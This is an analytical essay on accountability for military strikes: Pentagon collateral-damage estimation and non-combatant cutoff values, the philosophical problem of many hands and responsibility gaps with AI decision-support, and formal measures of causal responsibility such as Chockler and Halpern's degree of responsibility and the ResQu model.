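The Joint Chiefs of Staff are frank about the method's limits. They warn that its values are not "ground truth, an exact science, or flawless data", and that estimates are perishable. They list several things that the method does not predict or cover:

- People whose presence nobody can reasonably foresee, such as pedestrians and passing drivers.
- Weapons that malfunction or miss for unknown reasons, and crews who change their tactics.
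- Secondary explosions, for example if a bomb sets off stored ammunition or fuel.
- Unusual ground. The tables assume rolling terrain and soft soil, and on flat, open ground the danger can reach much further.
- Tank guns, machine guns, small rockets and similar direct-fire weapons, for which forces do not need to make an estimate at all.

They add that scientists have not measured the effects of debris thrown by a blast, although forces have seen it seriously endanger civilians.

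A US strike in Mosul on 17 March 2017 involved two of these gaps. Defense Daily reports that US forces dropped a guided bomb on a building to kill two snipers. According to the Pentagon, the bomb also set off explosives planted by Islamic State, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days. Brigadier General John Richardson, the human in the loop, had the authority to approve or refuse the strike but did not know that civilians were inside. The investigating officer concluded that Richardson would have refused if he had known.

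Even without such surprises, it is unclear how accurate the estimates are on average. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeter who later investigated airstrikes for the United Nations, told Defense Daily that the military never checks expected deaths against actual deaths. He said that the NATO-led force in Afghanistan had investigated on the ground, but that this stopped in 2015. He also recalled using old census figures for the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

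A Pentagon spokesman told Defense Daily that civilian casualties have too many causes for statistics to show how well any one tool reduces them. Larry Lewis, who co-wrote a study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed. He said that predicted and actual outcomes differ and that the Pentagon needs statistics to calibrate its tools. Lewis has the better case, because a forecaster can compare forecasts with outcomes without knowing what caused each outcome. The Pentagon says that it regularly updates the method using analysis of weapons and strikes. But in 2009, trainee analysts passed the casualty exercise if they came within 10 percent of the approved answer. This tests whether analysts agree with their instructors, whose answer could itself be wrong. Defense Daily also quotes the argument that correcting the model where it overestimates casualties would give commanders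 more freedom to act.

### The non-combatant cutoff value

The limit of ten in the worked example is a *non-combatant cutoff value*, the number of expected civilian casualties above which a strike needs approval from a higher authority. Under the 2015 rules, the Secretary of Defense or the President sets the value, but if neither has, a combatant commander may set it. A strike above the value is "level 5 high" and goes to the Secretary or the President, unless they have delegated the decision. In the example, the commander can attack the headquarters at night without seeking approval, but someone more senior must accept the 60 expected casualties of a daytime attack.

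Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer, traced the idea of a preset limit on expected civilian deaths to 7 October 2001, the first night of the war in Afghanistan. He was running the operations cell for an armed drone that had found Mullah Omar, the Taliban's leader. A military lawyer in Florida stopped the strike because nobody could prove that the four people around Omar were not civilians. Gersten told Defense Daily that US Central Command held a conference some months later to agree on numbers, mainly so that commanders would have a definite answer for lawyers and other doubters.

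The limit on expected civilian deaths was 30 for the invasion of Iraq in 2003. During much of the Obama administration, it was zero for most targets, until officials relaxed the rules at the end of 2016. But the limit varied with the value of the target. According to Gersten, it was 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander.

The Pentagon stopped using cutoff values in 2018. Its spokesman told Defense Daily that officials "did not find them to be either effective or useful". When he spoke, the Pentagon was preparing a broader policy on civilian harm, and it was unclear whether that policy would bring back the values or introduce a non-numerical substitute. The 2018 targeting manual still ties approval authority to predicted civilian harm, so removing the values did not let any officer accept any number of casualties.

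Supporters of the cutoff think it makes commanders consider civilians. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that without a number or something like it, nothing forces a discussion of how much harm is acceptable. Chris Woods, the director of Airwars, argued that commanders who fight from the air are cut off from the people below and need a check. He said there was strong evidence that lower cutoffs lead to less civilian harm. This is plausible, but a command that sets a low cutoff has probably also given other cautious orders, so it is hard to tell how much of the reduction comes from the cutoff.

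David Deptula, a retired general who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, objected that a value of zero is far stricter than international law. In his view, it prolongs wars and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. His objection applies more to a very low value than to having a value at all. A cutoff does not forbid a strike, and referring the decision to a superior causes little delay if the superior answers quickly. Gersten similarly complained that a fixed number does not account for the confusion and speed of combat, which commanders train throughout their careers to handle.

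Garlasco raised a more serious objection, that comparing a forecast with a limit is of little use if nobody can trust the forecast. Estimates of 8 and 12 civilian deaths may differ only because of a guess about school attendance, yet the local commander decides on the first strike and the Secretary of Defense decides on the second. Still, a rough estimate can distinguish a strike near an empty field from one near a crowded apartment block, and that may be good enough for deciding who should review a strike.

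If a superior approves every request, referring the decision to them adds little judgement, though it gives an inquiry a second person to question. Gersten recalled waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for a value of 15. He said that "100 times out of 100" Austin told him to do what he saw best. Gersten may have asked only when he had a strong case, and he may have been exaggerating.

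### Assigning the decision or replacing it

One can read the procedure as matching each level of expected harm with a named person who must answer for accepting it. On this reading, the estimate determines who decides, and that person must still judge whether the strike is right. The rules support this reading. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the estimate as one input to the commander's decision and require staff to explain the uncertainties in their efforts to reduce the harm. France's military doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), likewise presents collateral damage estimation as a tool to support decisions rather than a restrictive framework.

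The opposite reading is that officers come to treat keeping within the number as the moral judgement itself. Proportionality also depends on military advantage, but the casualty worksheet has no space for it. With a cutoff of ten, eight expected casualties are "low" whether the target is a senior commander or a parked lorry, although eight casualties for a lorry could well be excessive. Even the Joint Chiefs of Staff shorten the fifth question when they introduce level 5, keeping the part about referring the decision upwards and omitting the part about whether the harm is excessive. Gersten's history also supports this reading, since he said that a commander with a value of six who saw four people could tell the lawyers to stand down.

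The written rules support the first reading, but the commander has an incentive to adopt the second, because approving a strike below the cutoff follows the procedure, while he may have to explain why he let a target go if he rejects it. Abolishing the cutoff removes the temptation to treat ten expected casualties as an allowance, but it also removes a clear rule that someone more senior must be involved when the estimate reaches eleven.

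Both readings assume that the target is labeled correctly. If it isn't, the procedure can send the decision to the wrong person. In the clinic case, with the patients uncounted, the estimate would have been zero unless other civilians were nearby, and an estimate of zero would not have sent the strike to a higher commander under any cutoff. The more civilians a false military label hides, the more the real danger exceeds what the person approving the strike is authorized to accept. Misidentification causes most collateral damage incidents, so the cutoff is least reliable in the cases where commanders most need a second opinion.

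The commander could truthfully tell a board of inquiry that he had approved a strike with no expected civilian casualties. Whether that excused him would depend on what he knew about the lapsed reviews.

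## The problem of many hands

Suppose the board of inquiry into the clinic strike excuses the commander and then questions everyone else. The officer who wrote the label points out that it was true at the time. The clerk says nobody in the office kept up with the yearly reviews. The analyst had four minutes, and a colleague would have confirmed the target if she hadn't. The lawyer and the aircrew relied on the file. The software company shows that its software combined the records correctly and that the mistake was in the records. If the board accepts all these excuses, it will have to report that nobody is to blame for an attack that killed nineteen people and should never have happened.

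The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), an article about government. In *The Problem of Many Hands* (2004), he complains that philosophers tend to imagine a "lonely leader" who gathers the information, agonises and acts by himself. Hardly anyone in the joint targeting cycle works alone in this way.

### Blaming the top or the group

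Thompson rejects two common answers. The *hierarchical* answer is to blame whoever is highest in the chain of authority. This is simple and gives leaders a reason to run their organisations carefully. But Thompson observes in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) that leaders who "take responsibility" usually suffer few consequences, at least in political organisations, and that the search for others who are responsible often stops there. If a general accepts full responsibility on television and keeps his post, he also protects the clerk and the analyst, and the reviews may continue to lapse. If he loses it, that may be unfair, because he may have had no way to prevent the strike.

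The *collective* answer is to blame the whole group. Thompson objects that this makes all the members equally blameworthy or excuses them all, regardless of what each one did. It would treat an analyst who had complained about the database for months the same as the clerk who neglected it. A person who expects the same blame however she behaves also has less reason to open the folder.

Thompson prefers *personal responsibility*, judging each official by the usual conditions of causation, knowledge and freedom from compulsion. But he is unusually strict about excuses, and in *Designing Responsibility* (2017) he examines several that officials often use.

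One excuse is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." This is often true in organisations, where one employee can easily replace another. But if it excuses an analyst, it also excuses the colleague who would have taken her place, and so on until nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, supposing that no other act would have been enough to produce that outcome.

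Another excuse is "I had no choice", which usually means that the official did not choose the options. Thompson's example is the regulation of deep-water oil drilling. Regulators may have had to let companies take greater risks, but they could have insisted that companies spend more on safety. Similarly, the analyst may have had to clear a hundred suggestions in a shift, but perhaps she could have marked the ones she had not properly checked.

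On this approach, one official can be more responsible than another, although Thompson does not think that compensation should be divided in proportion to fault. He also admits that personal responsibility has a limit, because after a disaster one can blame every individual as much as they deserve and still find that the harm far exceeds their combined faults. Skipping a review or rushing a check normally earns a reprimand, but here nineteen people died. However, the same mismatch arises when a single driver glances at his phone and kills a family. The mismatch may show only that small faults can have terrible results, not that some of the blame is unaccounted for.

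### The argument that nobody is to blame

Thompson's problem is mainly one of finding out who is responsible. Some philosophers use a narrower definition, on which there is nobody to find. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, a review of a book by Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart, the three define the problem as a situation in which one can reasonably hold a collective morally responsible for an outcome but cannot reasonably hold any individual responsible for it. The clinic strike meets this definition only if an argument like the following one works:

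1. The attack on the clinic was wrongful.
2. Each contributor lacked either control over the attack or knowledge of what the building was.
3. A person deserves blame for an outcome only if they had both control and knowledge.
4. So nobody deserves blame for the attack on the clinic.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

Most people would agree that the attack was wrongful. If the clinic had opened the night before and everyone had taken reasonable care, many would instead call the strike a terrible accident. The attack seems wrongful because the attackers could have verified the target and did not. In that case, somebody probably failed to do something they should have done and is a candidate for blame. Anyone who keeps the first two premises has to claim that the air force as a whole fell short even though each of its members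 did everything one could reasonably ask.

Suppose every office in an air force follows its rules, but no rule makes it anyone's job to tell the keepers of the no-strike list about new clinics. The air force could easily have learned about a new clinic, but no individual was supposed to find out. Investigators can then ask who designed the rules. Thompson warns that this may only lead to more hands, because some of the designers have left, some people noticed the flaw but lacked the power to fix it, and others had the power but did not notice. He adds that the people with the power usually should have known about the flaw.

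The claim that each contributor lacked control is weak in this case. In a chain of approvals, a strike goes ahead only if everyone says yes, so many of the contributors could have stopped or at least delayed it by saying no. Even contributors who really were powerless may not be excused. *Being implicated* describes three passersby who each hear a man calling from a house that has collapsed in an earthquake. He is pinned under a beam that would take two people to lift. None of the three knows about the others, and none stops, because the place looks dirty and the weather is bad. Each could truthfully say that one rescuer would not have been enough, but it still seems fitting to be indignant at all three over his death.

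So the argument depends mostly on ignorance. The analyst's ignorance is probably culpable, because the analyst never opened the folder. For people higher up, Thompson offers a useful standard. An executive can be responsible for an employee's mistake without having foreseen it, if he should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. An oil executive should expect crews to neglect safety when they have strong incentives to finish quickly. A commander whose analysts clear a hundred suggestions in a shift should likewise expect them to leave some folders unopened.

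This gives the commander a duty to ask. It takes ten seconds to ask when someone last checked what a building was used for. But the duty has limits, because a commander who rechecked everything in eighty target folders would be doing his staff's jobs instead of his own. He can reasonably rely on people whose job is to know, unless he has a particular reason to doubt them, such as knowing that the reviews had lapsed.

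Blame may not always require control. *Complicity* is knowingly contributing to a wrong that other people commit. A man who drives robbers to a bank is complicit in the robbery even if they could have taken a taxi. Nobody in the clinic case knew they were helping to attack a clinic, so they were not complicit in the attack. But they may have been complicit in an office practice of confirming targets without reading the files. Thompson recommends describing the wrong differently in this way. It may be impossible to name anyone who caused "the environmental harm" of an oil spill, but easier to name the people who failed to take the usual precautions when drilling the well.

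The argument therefore fails for the clinic strike. The clerk and the analyst have poor excuses, and the argument shows at most that no individual deserves blame for the whole disaster.

### Void, dilution and concealment

When an inquiry ends without naming anyone, the reason may be any of the following:

- A *void*: nobody meets the conditions for blame. This would be true if the clinic had opened overnight and everyone had checked the building properly the day before.
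- *Dilution*: several people meet the conditions, but each of them feels only slightly responsible. The clerk thinks of the strike as the analyst's mistake, and she thinks of it as the clerk's.
- *Concealment*: at least one person meets the conditions, but outsiders cannot tell who. This would be true if the air force announced only that "the building was misidentified".

A responsibility void calls for new duties, since nobody neglected the existing ones. Clearer duties help against dilution, and good records help against concealment. The three are easy to confuse because they look much the same to the public. Thompson's 2014 article describes dilution and concealment together: when many people are involved, those who bear some responsibility are less likely to see it, and others are less likely to hold them responsible.

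The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately concealed who was at fault. Its ten members produced a 567-page report in which they expressly declined to blame individuals. One of the two chairmen later explained that a list of bad actors "would have blown the commission apart". Thompson notes that they resorted to phrases such as "information was not shared", which leave out who failed to share it. He argues that this also weakened the recommendations, because readers could not tell which jobs needed redesigning. The commission's restraint was defensible, since witnesses may speak more freely if they do not expect blame, but its drawbacks were considerable.

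Investigators of the Deepwater Horizon explosion, which killed eleven oil workers in 2010, traced its immediate causes to a series of identifiable mistakes but did not try to assign blame for each one. Thompson's cases show that an investigation can stop long before it has established that nobody was at fault. He chose them to illustrate an argument, so they do not show how common real voids are.

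Computers can make it harder to tell who was. In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computing. She and her co-authors revisit them in Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*:

- *Many hands.* No single person in a software company makes all the decisions. Different teams write different modules, the finished program depends on other programs, and the hardware can fail too.
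- *Bugs.* Developers treat errors as a natural hazard of software, like bad weather, and so as nobody's fault.
- *The computer as scapegoat.* People stop looking for a human cause once they have blamed the machine. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which plays a causal role but intends nothing.
- *Ownership without liability.* Companies own the software and profit from it but disclaim responsibility for harm in the terms of service.

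The first three barriers mostly hide who is at fault or discourage people from asking. The fourth lets a company escape the consequences even when everyone knows what it did.

Machine learning raises some of the barriers to accountability. One group collects the data, another chooses the type of model, a third decides which version is best, and a fourth monitors it in use. They often start from a model trained by another company, which is itself the work of many people. Cooper and colleagues nonetheless regard tracing a harm through these contributions as a solvable technical problem. If they are right, the involvement of many people usually hides who is responsible rather than leaving no one responsible.

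They also explain how statistics can provide an excuse. In their hypothetical example, a system for detecting skin cancer has an expected accuracy of 94 percent. As long as it performs that well, its developers can describe each wrong diagnosis as an expected error. But someone decided that six errors in a hundred were acceptable, and that person can be asked to defend the decision, even if the developers are blameless for a particular error that nobody could have predicted. The same applies to whoever approved the reported use of Lavender with an error rate of about 10 percent.

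### Three officers who approve a strike they all oppose

A group's rules for combining judgements can produce what looks much like a responsibility void. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit study a voting paradox, the *discursive dilemma*, in which a group can reach a conclusion that none of its members accepts.

Suppose a board of three officers has to decide whether a strike is lawful. They agree that it is lawful only if the target is military, the expected civilian harm is not excessive, and the force has taken feasible precautions. Each officer doubts that a different condition is met.

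| | Target is military | Harm is not excessive | Precautions are adequate | Strike is lawful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Officer B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Officer C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 3 to 0 |

The board approves the strike if the officers vote on each condition and let those results decide, but rejects it unanimously if they vote on the strike itself. This matters because the strike is unlawful if even one of the three doubts is correct.

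Armed forces divide the question among offices, though they do not usually vote in this way. A validation board considers whether the target qualifies, specialists estimate the civilian harm, and a lawyer reviews the result. Each may have doubts about another office's work that nobody asks about. The commander can then see three approvals for a strike that no office would have approved as a whole.

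Pettit argues that the members of such a board are not responsible for its decision, since they all opposed it. Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, reply that each member could have voted strategically. Officer A, for example, could have voted "no" on civilian harm, even though she thought it acceptable, to stop a strike she considered unlawful. They consider this reasonable and say that a responsibility void arises only if morality forbids it.

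Strategic voting is an awkward remedy on a targeting board, because an officer who misreports her judgement of civilian harm corrupts the record that others rely on. It would be better for her to say that she thinks the strike is unlawful and ask for a vote on it. If she stays silent, she shares the blame, and if the rules prevent her from speaking, the people who wrote them bear some responsibility. The paradox shows that a group's judgement can differ from those of all its members, but it doesn't show that nobody is to blame for acting on it. A human in the loop can prevent the problem by reconsidering the whole question, but not by counting the approvals.

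Braham and van Hees also prove a more general theorem about shared decisions. They hold a person responsible for a feature of an outcome if the person helped cause it and had an alternative that was less likely to contribute to it. The theorem concerns three properties of a decision procedure:

- It is *complete* if it can never produce a void, so that someone is responsible for every feature of every outcome.
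- It is *uniform* if everyone who is responsible for any feature of an outcome is responsible for exactly the same features.
- It is *dictatorial* if one person can force any possible outcome, whatever the others do.

By the theorem, any procedure that is both complete and uniform is dictatorial. So when people really share a decision, in some possible situation either nobody is responsible for a feature of the outcome or different people are responsible for different features. Braham and van Hees call the first possibility a *void* and the second *fragmentation*, and they prefer fragmentation. But fragmentation requires outsiders to compare unlike contributions, such as a lawyer's bad advice and an analyst's hasty check, and everyone involved can dispute the comparison.

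Giving a commander the final say does not make him a dictator in this sense. He can prevent a strike, but he cannot by himself ensure that a strike hits a weapons store rather than a clinic, because that depends on what others have told him. Requiring his approval therefore doesn't avoid the choice between voids and fragmentation. The theorem does not establish how often either will occur, and some voids may concern features that nobody cares about.

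### Blaming the organisation

If the board's judgement is not the judgement of any officer, perhaps the board or the air force should take the blame. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) reports Pettit's claim to have found a "problem of no hands", in which a collective agent is responsible and none of its members are. An air force has goals, procedures for weighing evidence and the ability to change those procedures after a mistake, so it resembles a person who can respond to reasons. There are also practical arguments for holding an organisation responsible, since it can usually afford to compensate a widow, has the power to carry out reforms and still exists after the people involved have retired.

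The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* discusses critics of the idea, such as Max Weber and H. D. Lewis, who deny that groups can form intentions or deserve blame as people do. An air force, for example, has no conscience, and taxpayers, rather than careless officers, pay the compensation it owes.

Thompson thinks the practical importance of this dispute is unclear. Whether or not an organisation is a moral agent, a state can fine or condemn it, and individuals will bear the consequences and have to make the reforms. He objects only to holding the organisation *alone* responsible. This seems right. The widow should not have to wait for money until an inquiry has ranked the faults of a dozen people, but paying her does not settle whether the clerk and the analyst did wrong.

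There may also be no single organisation to blame. The clerk, the air force and the software company could belong to three separate bodies linked by little more than a contract. *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* argues that when people are just a random collection and don't cooperate, there is no entity beyond the individuals that could bear responsibility. The contributors to a strike are more closely connected than that, but the looser their connection, the harder it is to say what "the collective" is, and the less the definition by van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart applies.

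### Whether AI adds a new problem

Some philosophers think that AI creates a *responsibility gap* even without many hands. This is a harm for which blame seems due, although no person meets the conditions for it, because a machine's behaviour came between the people and the outcome. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that nobody may be responsible for what a learning machine does if its makers and operators cannot predict its behaviour. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2022) describes the worrying case, in which everyone does what they can to foresee failures and the weapon still makes an indiscriminate attack that no operator or programmer would have endorsed.

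If one person collected the data, trained the system, decided to use it and approved its suggestions, there would be no problem of many hands. But if the system then did something she could not reasonably have foreseen, there would still be a responsibility gap, so the two problems are different. The clinic strike as described involves only many hands, because the system passed on an old label and several people could have noticed that it was old.

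Accountability gaps may not be common. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler argues that any such gap results from institutions' deliberate or negligent choices, not from the technology. In his view, a force must not use a system whose behaviour it cannot reliably understand in the circumstances, and commanders who do so are culpable. He sees no difference between trusting an algorithm without question and ordering fire based on an unverified report. He adds that AI systems can keep better records than people under stress, though a record is only evidence for holding someone to account.

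Filler also compares the commander to a navy captain who loses her post after a collision that happened while she was asleep. This argument is weaker, because an institution can make someone answer for an outcome whether or not she deserves blame. His point about using poorly understood systems is stronger, and it fits Thompson's standard for executives. People who deploy a system that is wrong one time in ten cannot call its errors unforeseeable merely because they did not know which outputs would be wrong. The remaining gap consists of errors of a kind that nobody had reason to expect, and harm from systems that were reasonable to use despite their known risks.

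In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, Simpson argues that even a human in the loop may not be to blame. In 2016, the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts thought was bad. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it, and later commentary suggested that the move won the game. Simpson imagines a commander who receives an equally strange recommendation, such as sending tanks where infantry would normally go. She can't judge it by ordinary military principles, because it contradicts them. She can rely only on the system's general record, and other officials were responsible for testing and approving the system. Simpson concludes that if she follows the guidance on its use, any blame is more likely to fall on those officials, and that if the risk was proportionate, perhaps nobody is to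 blame.

He also extends this conclusion to unsurprising recommendations, which goes too far for targeting. A commander may have no independent way to assess an ingenious battle plan, but someone can check a factual claim like "this building is a weapons store" against a recent photograph. A good average record does not excuse ignoring evidence about the particular building.

Lack of time is a better excuse. Simpson describes a hypothetical defence system that has to hit 1,000 incoming targets in five seconds and fires only while an operator holds down a button. She is in the loop but has no time to judge any of the targets. Simpson doubts that she is responsible in the way that would justify holding her liable for a mistake. He adds that this arrangement could suit the military, which could blame her and avoid corporate responsibility.

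AI also makes the problem of many hands worse by adding people whom inquiries tend to overlook. In *Integrators at War*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) study the use of AI in decisions to go to war. They distinguish developers and users from *integrators*, who fit a system into an organisation and help users understand its output. When something goes wrong, they write, people commonly blame "design faults" or "user error". In the clinic case, an integrator might have decided that the analyst's screen would show the suggested target but not the date of its label. The code would then have worked as the developers intended, and the analyst would have seen everything on her screen. A board that questioned only the developers and the analyst would miss the integrator.

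## Measuring how much each input contributed

How much an input mattered to a decision depends more on how the pipeline combined the inputs than on how many there were. If a board of inquiry lists twelve contributors to the clinic strike, it doesn't follow that each bears a twelfth of the responsibility, or that the AI system that supplied one input and the commander who approved the result each played only a small part. Lawyers and computer scientists have devised several tests and measures of how much an input contributed. All of them start from causal responsibility, even the one called "blame".

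### Was the input a cause?

Under the usual legal test, the *but-for test*, an input caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) notes that legal liability requires a cause of this kind. The test works well for the clinic strike. If the analyst had rejected the suggestion and nobody had overruled her, the strike would not have happened, so her confirmation was a cause. The commander's approval was also a cause, and so was the skipped review, assuming the clerk would have found out about the clinic.

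The but-for test fails when either of two inputs would have been enough on its own. Suppose an AI system and an old target list both pointed the analyst to the building on the same morning. The strike would still have happened if either one had been missing, so under the test neither was a cause, even though the strike needed at least one of them. The software company and the keeper of the list could each avoid responsibility by pointing to the other.

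In 1985 the legal scholar Richard Wright defended a test that handles such cases. An input is a cause if it was a *necessary element of a sufficient set*, meaning a set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the outcome but would not have been enough without that input. The AI system's suggestion, the analyst's confirmation and the commander's approval make up such a set. Removing the suggestion from the set leaves the two people with nothing to approve, so the suggestion was a cause. The list was also a cause, because it makes up another such set with the confirmation and the approval. The colour of the folder was not a cause, because every set that is sufficient with it is also sufficient without it.

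Wright's test gives only a yes or a no, however, and a board may want to know whether some causes mattered more than others.

### Counting the changes

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn causation into a matter of degree. Their main example is an election. If Mr B beats Mr G by 6 votes to 5, each of Mr B's voters could have changed the result by switching. If he wins 11–0, no single voter could have, but it seems odd to conclude that nobody's vote helped him win. Chockler and Halpern therefore ask how many *other* votes would have to change before a given voter became decisive. At 11–0 the answer is five, because five switches make it 6–5. Their general definition is:

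*Degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1)*

An input that was a cause of the outcome scores 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that input. In a majority vote, each voter on the winning side scores 1/6 at 11–0, 1/501 at 1001–0, and 1 at 6–5. An input that was not a cause scores 0.

Applying the definition to a pipeline requires a variable for each input and an equation for how each variable depends on the others. An analyst can then change some variables and work out what would have followed. The changes to other inputs must not alter the outcome while the input in question keeps its actual value. Without this rule, almost any input could be made to look decisive. In the election, the five switches meet the rule because Mr B still wins after them.

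The scores are not shares of a total, because in a 6–5 vote each of the six voters in the majority scores 1. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for the measure.

### Two pipelines

Suppose a strike goes ahead only if an AI system suggests the target, an analyst confirms it, a lawyer clears it, a commander approves it and a crew fires. Any of the five could have stopped the strike without any other change, so *k* is 0 and each scores 1. Each would still score 1 if there were fifty such steps. Adding a reviewer with a veto therefore doesn't dilute anyone's responsibility in this sense, and it adds another person who scores 1. By contrast, if a panel of three reviewers decides by majority and approves a strike unanimously, one of them has to switch before either of the others is decisive, so each scores only 1/2.

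Now suppose the target can enter through either the AI system or the old list, and an analyst and a commander must then both approve it. The strike depends on the AI system only if the target is taken off the old list. That is one change, so the AI system scores 1/2, and so does the list. The analyst and the commander still score 1, because the strike needs both their approvals either way.

| Input | But-for cause? | Necessary element of a sufficient set? | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
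|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | No | Yes | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| Old list | No | Yes | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| Analyst | Yes | Yes | 1 | 5/12 |
| Commander | Yes | Yes | 1 | 5/12 |

The last column gives each contributor's *Shapley value*, a measure from game theory, for readers who want shares that add up to 1. Chockler and Halpern admit that their own measure gives the only voter in a 1–0 election the same score as each of the hundred winning voters in a 100–99 election, and they mention work on an alternative that uses the Shapley value. If contributors arrive one at a time, each one's share is the fraction of all possible orders in which its arrival makes the outcome possible. In the five-step pipeline, everyone gets 1/5, so the intuition about small shares is right. But in the pipeline with two routes, the commander is one of four contributors and has five times the AI system's share. The AI system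 completes the strike only if it arrives after both people and before the list, which happens in 2 of the 24 orders.

These results depend on the two routes being independent. In the clinic case, an old target list could easily be a printout of the database that the AI system used. Correcting the outdated record in that database would then have removed the building from both routes, so the record scores 1, while the AI system and the list still score 1/2 each. A board that modelled only the two routes would miss the record, which mattered more than either.

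An input's score can also depend on timing. Chockler and Halpern describe two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it a moment before Billy's would have, so only her throw is a cause. In the same way, an old list that nobody reached before the strike scores 0. Suzy's score is 1 or 1/2, depending on whether the modeller considers a situation in which Billy throws accurately but somehow misses. The later review *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) also makes her score depend on which imagined situations are allowed.

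Someone with an interest in the result could exploit this freedom. If a software company counts five old lists as five separate inputs, its product scores 1/6. If the widow's lawyer groups the lists as "paper records", the product scores 1/2. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, so a board should ask to see the model before accepting the score.

### Adding what people believed

The degree of responsibility depends on the actual facts, including facts that nobody knew. Chockler and Halpern define a separate *degree of blame*, which is the person's expected degree of responsibility given what they believed before acting. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. But if each marksman thinks all ten are equally likely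 to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

The analyst's degree of blame for civilian deaths could work out as follows, with invented probabilities. Before confirming the target, she considers three situations possible:

- The building is a weapons store with no civilians in it (95 percent). Her confirmation causes no civilian deaths, so its degree of responsibility is 0.
- It is a civilian building, and forces will attack it only if she confirms it (4 percent). The degree of responsibility is 1.
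- It is a civilian building, but a colleague has also confirmed it and either confirmation is enough (1 percent). The degree of responsibility is 1/2.

Her degree of blame is (0.95 × 0) + (0.04 × 1) + (0.01 × 0.5) = 0.045. If she had opened the folder and seen the red crescent, she might have put the chance of a weapons store at 10 percent. With the other 90 percent divided in the same proportions as before, her degree of blame would be (0.72 × 1) + (0.18 × 0.5) = 0.81.

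So her score is 0.045 based on what she believed and 0.81 based on what she would have believed if she had done her job. The formula doesn't determine which score a board should use. Chockler and Halpern make the same point about a doctor who has never heard of a drug's well-documented side effects, and they leave lawyers to argue over which beliefs count. The choice is especially important with AI, because scoring people on their actual beliefs would let an overconfident system reduce the blame of everyone who trusted it. If the analyst's screen had shown "99 percent confidence" and she had believed it, her score on her actual beliefs would have fallen to 0.009. That is a good reason to ask what people should have believed.

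### How much a person adds to a machine

A commander who approves everything his software suggests still has a degree of responsibility of 1 for each strike, because he could have refused. In another sense, he contributes nothing, since anyone who has seen the software's output already knows what he will decide. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure of this second kind of contribution. They object that Chockler and Halpern's measure looks back at one known set of actions, whereas people who design systems need to know what a human will contribute on average over many uncertain cases. Their formula for a person who has the final say is:

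*Human share = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)*

*Z* is the final decision and *Y* is the machine's output. *H* is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, calculated as −Σ *p* log₂ *p* over the probabilities *p* of the possible results. A decision that is equally likely to be yes or no has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain one has an entropy of 0. *H(Z | Y)* is the uncertainty left about the decision once the machine's output is known. The human share is 0 if the output fully determines the decision and 1 if it gives no information about the decision.

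An analyst's share can be much larger than the rate at which she departs from the system. Suppose the system marks half of all buildings as targets, and she departs from it one time in ten, equally often in each direction. *H(Z)* is 1 bit and *H(Z | Y)* is about 0.47, so her share is 47 percent. If she departs from it one time in a hundred, her share is 8 percent.

Douer and Meyer apply the formula to a weapon that finds and classifies objects but attacks only if a human authorises it. In their main example, one object in five is a real target. The human has some independent information, knows how reliable the machine is, shares its designers' priorities and makes the best possible use of all this. The human share falls below 20 percent when the machine is more than twice as good as the human at telling targets from other objects, and is close to zero when it is more than three times as good.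 The human is still in the loop and can overrule the machine at any time, but hardly ever has a good reason to. The share rises again if the human and the designers have very different priorities, for example about how bad it is to hit a civilian, because a sensible human then relies less on the machine.

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) studied an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor there reports that a milk container is empty, an operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent. If the sensor is wrong, the detergent ruins the milk. The sensor's alerts are right 99.975 percent of the time, while the operators think their memory of which containers are full is right about 90 percent of the time. So when the sensor reports that a container is empty but the operator believes it still holds milk, there is a 99.8 percent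 chance it is empty.

Climbing up to check costs about 750 shekels in lost production, and wrongly flushing a container costs 5,040. For an operator who has doubts, checking costs about 748 shekels on average, while flushing costs only about 11. The best policy is always to obey the alert, which makes the human share zero. Yet several of the operator's colleagues, including two managers, held the operator fully responsible for a hypothetical loss of milk worth 10,000 shekels.

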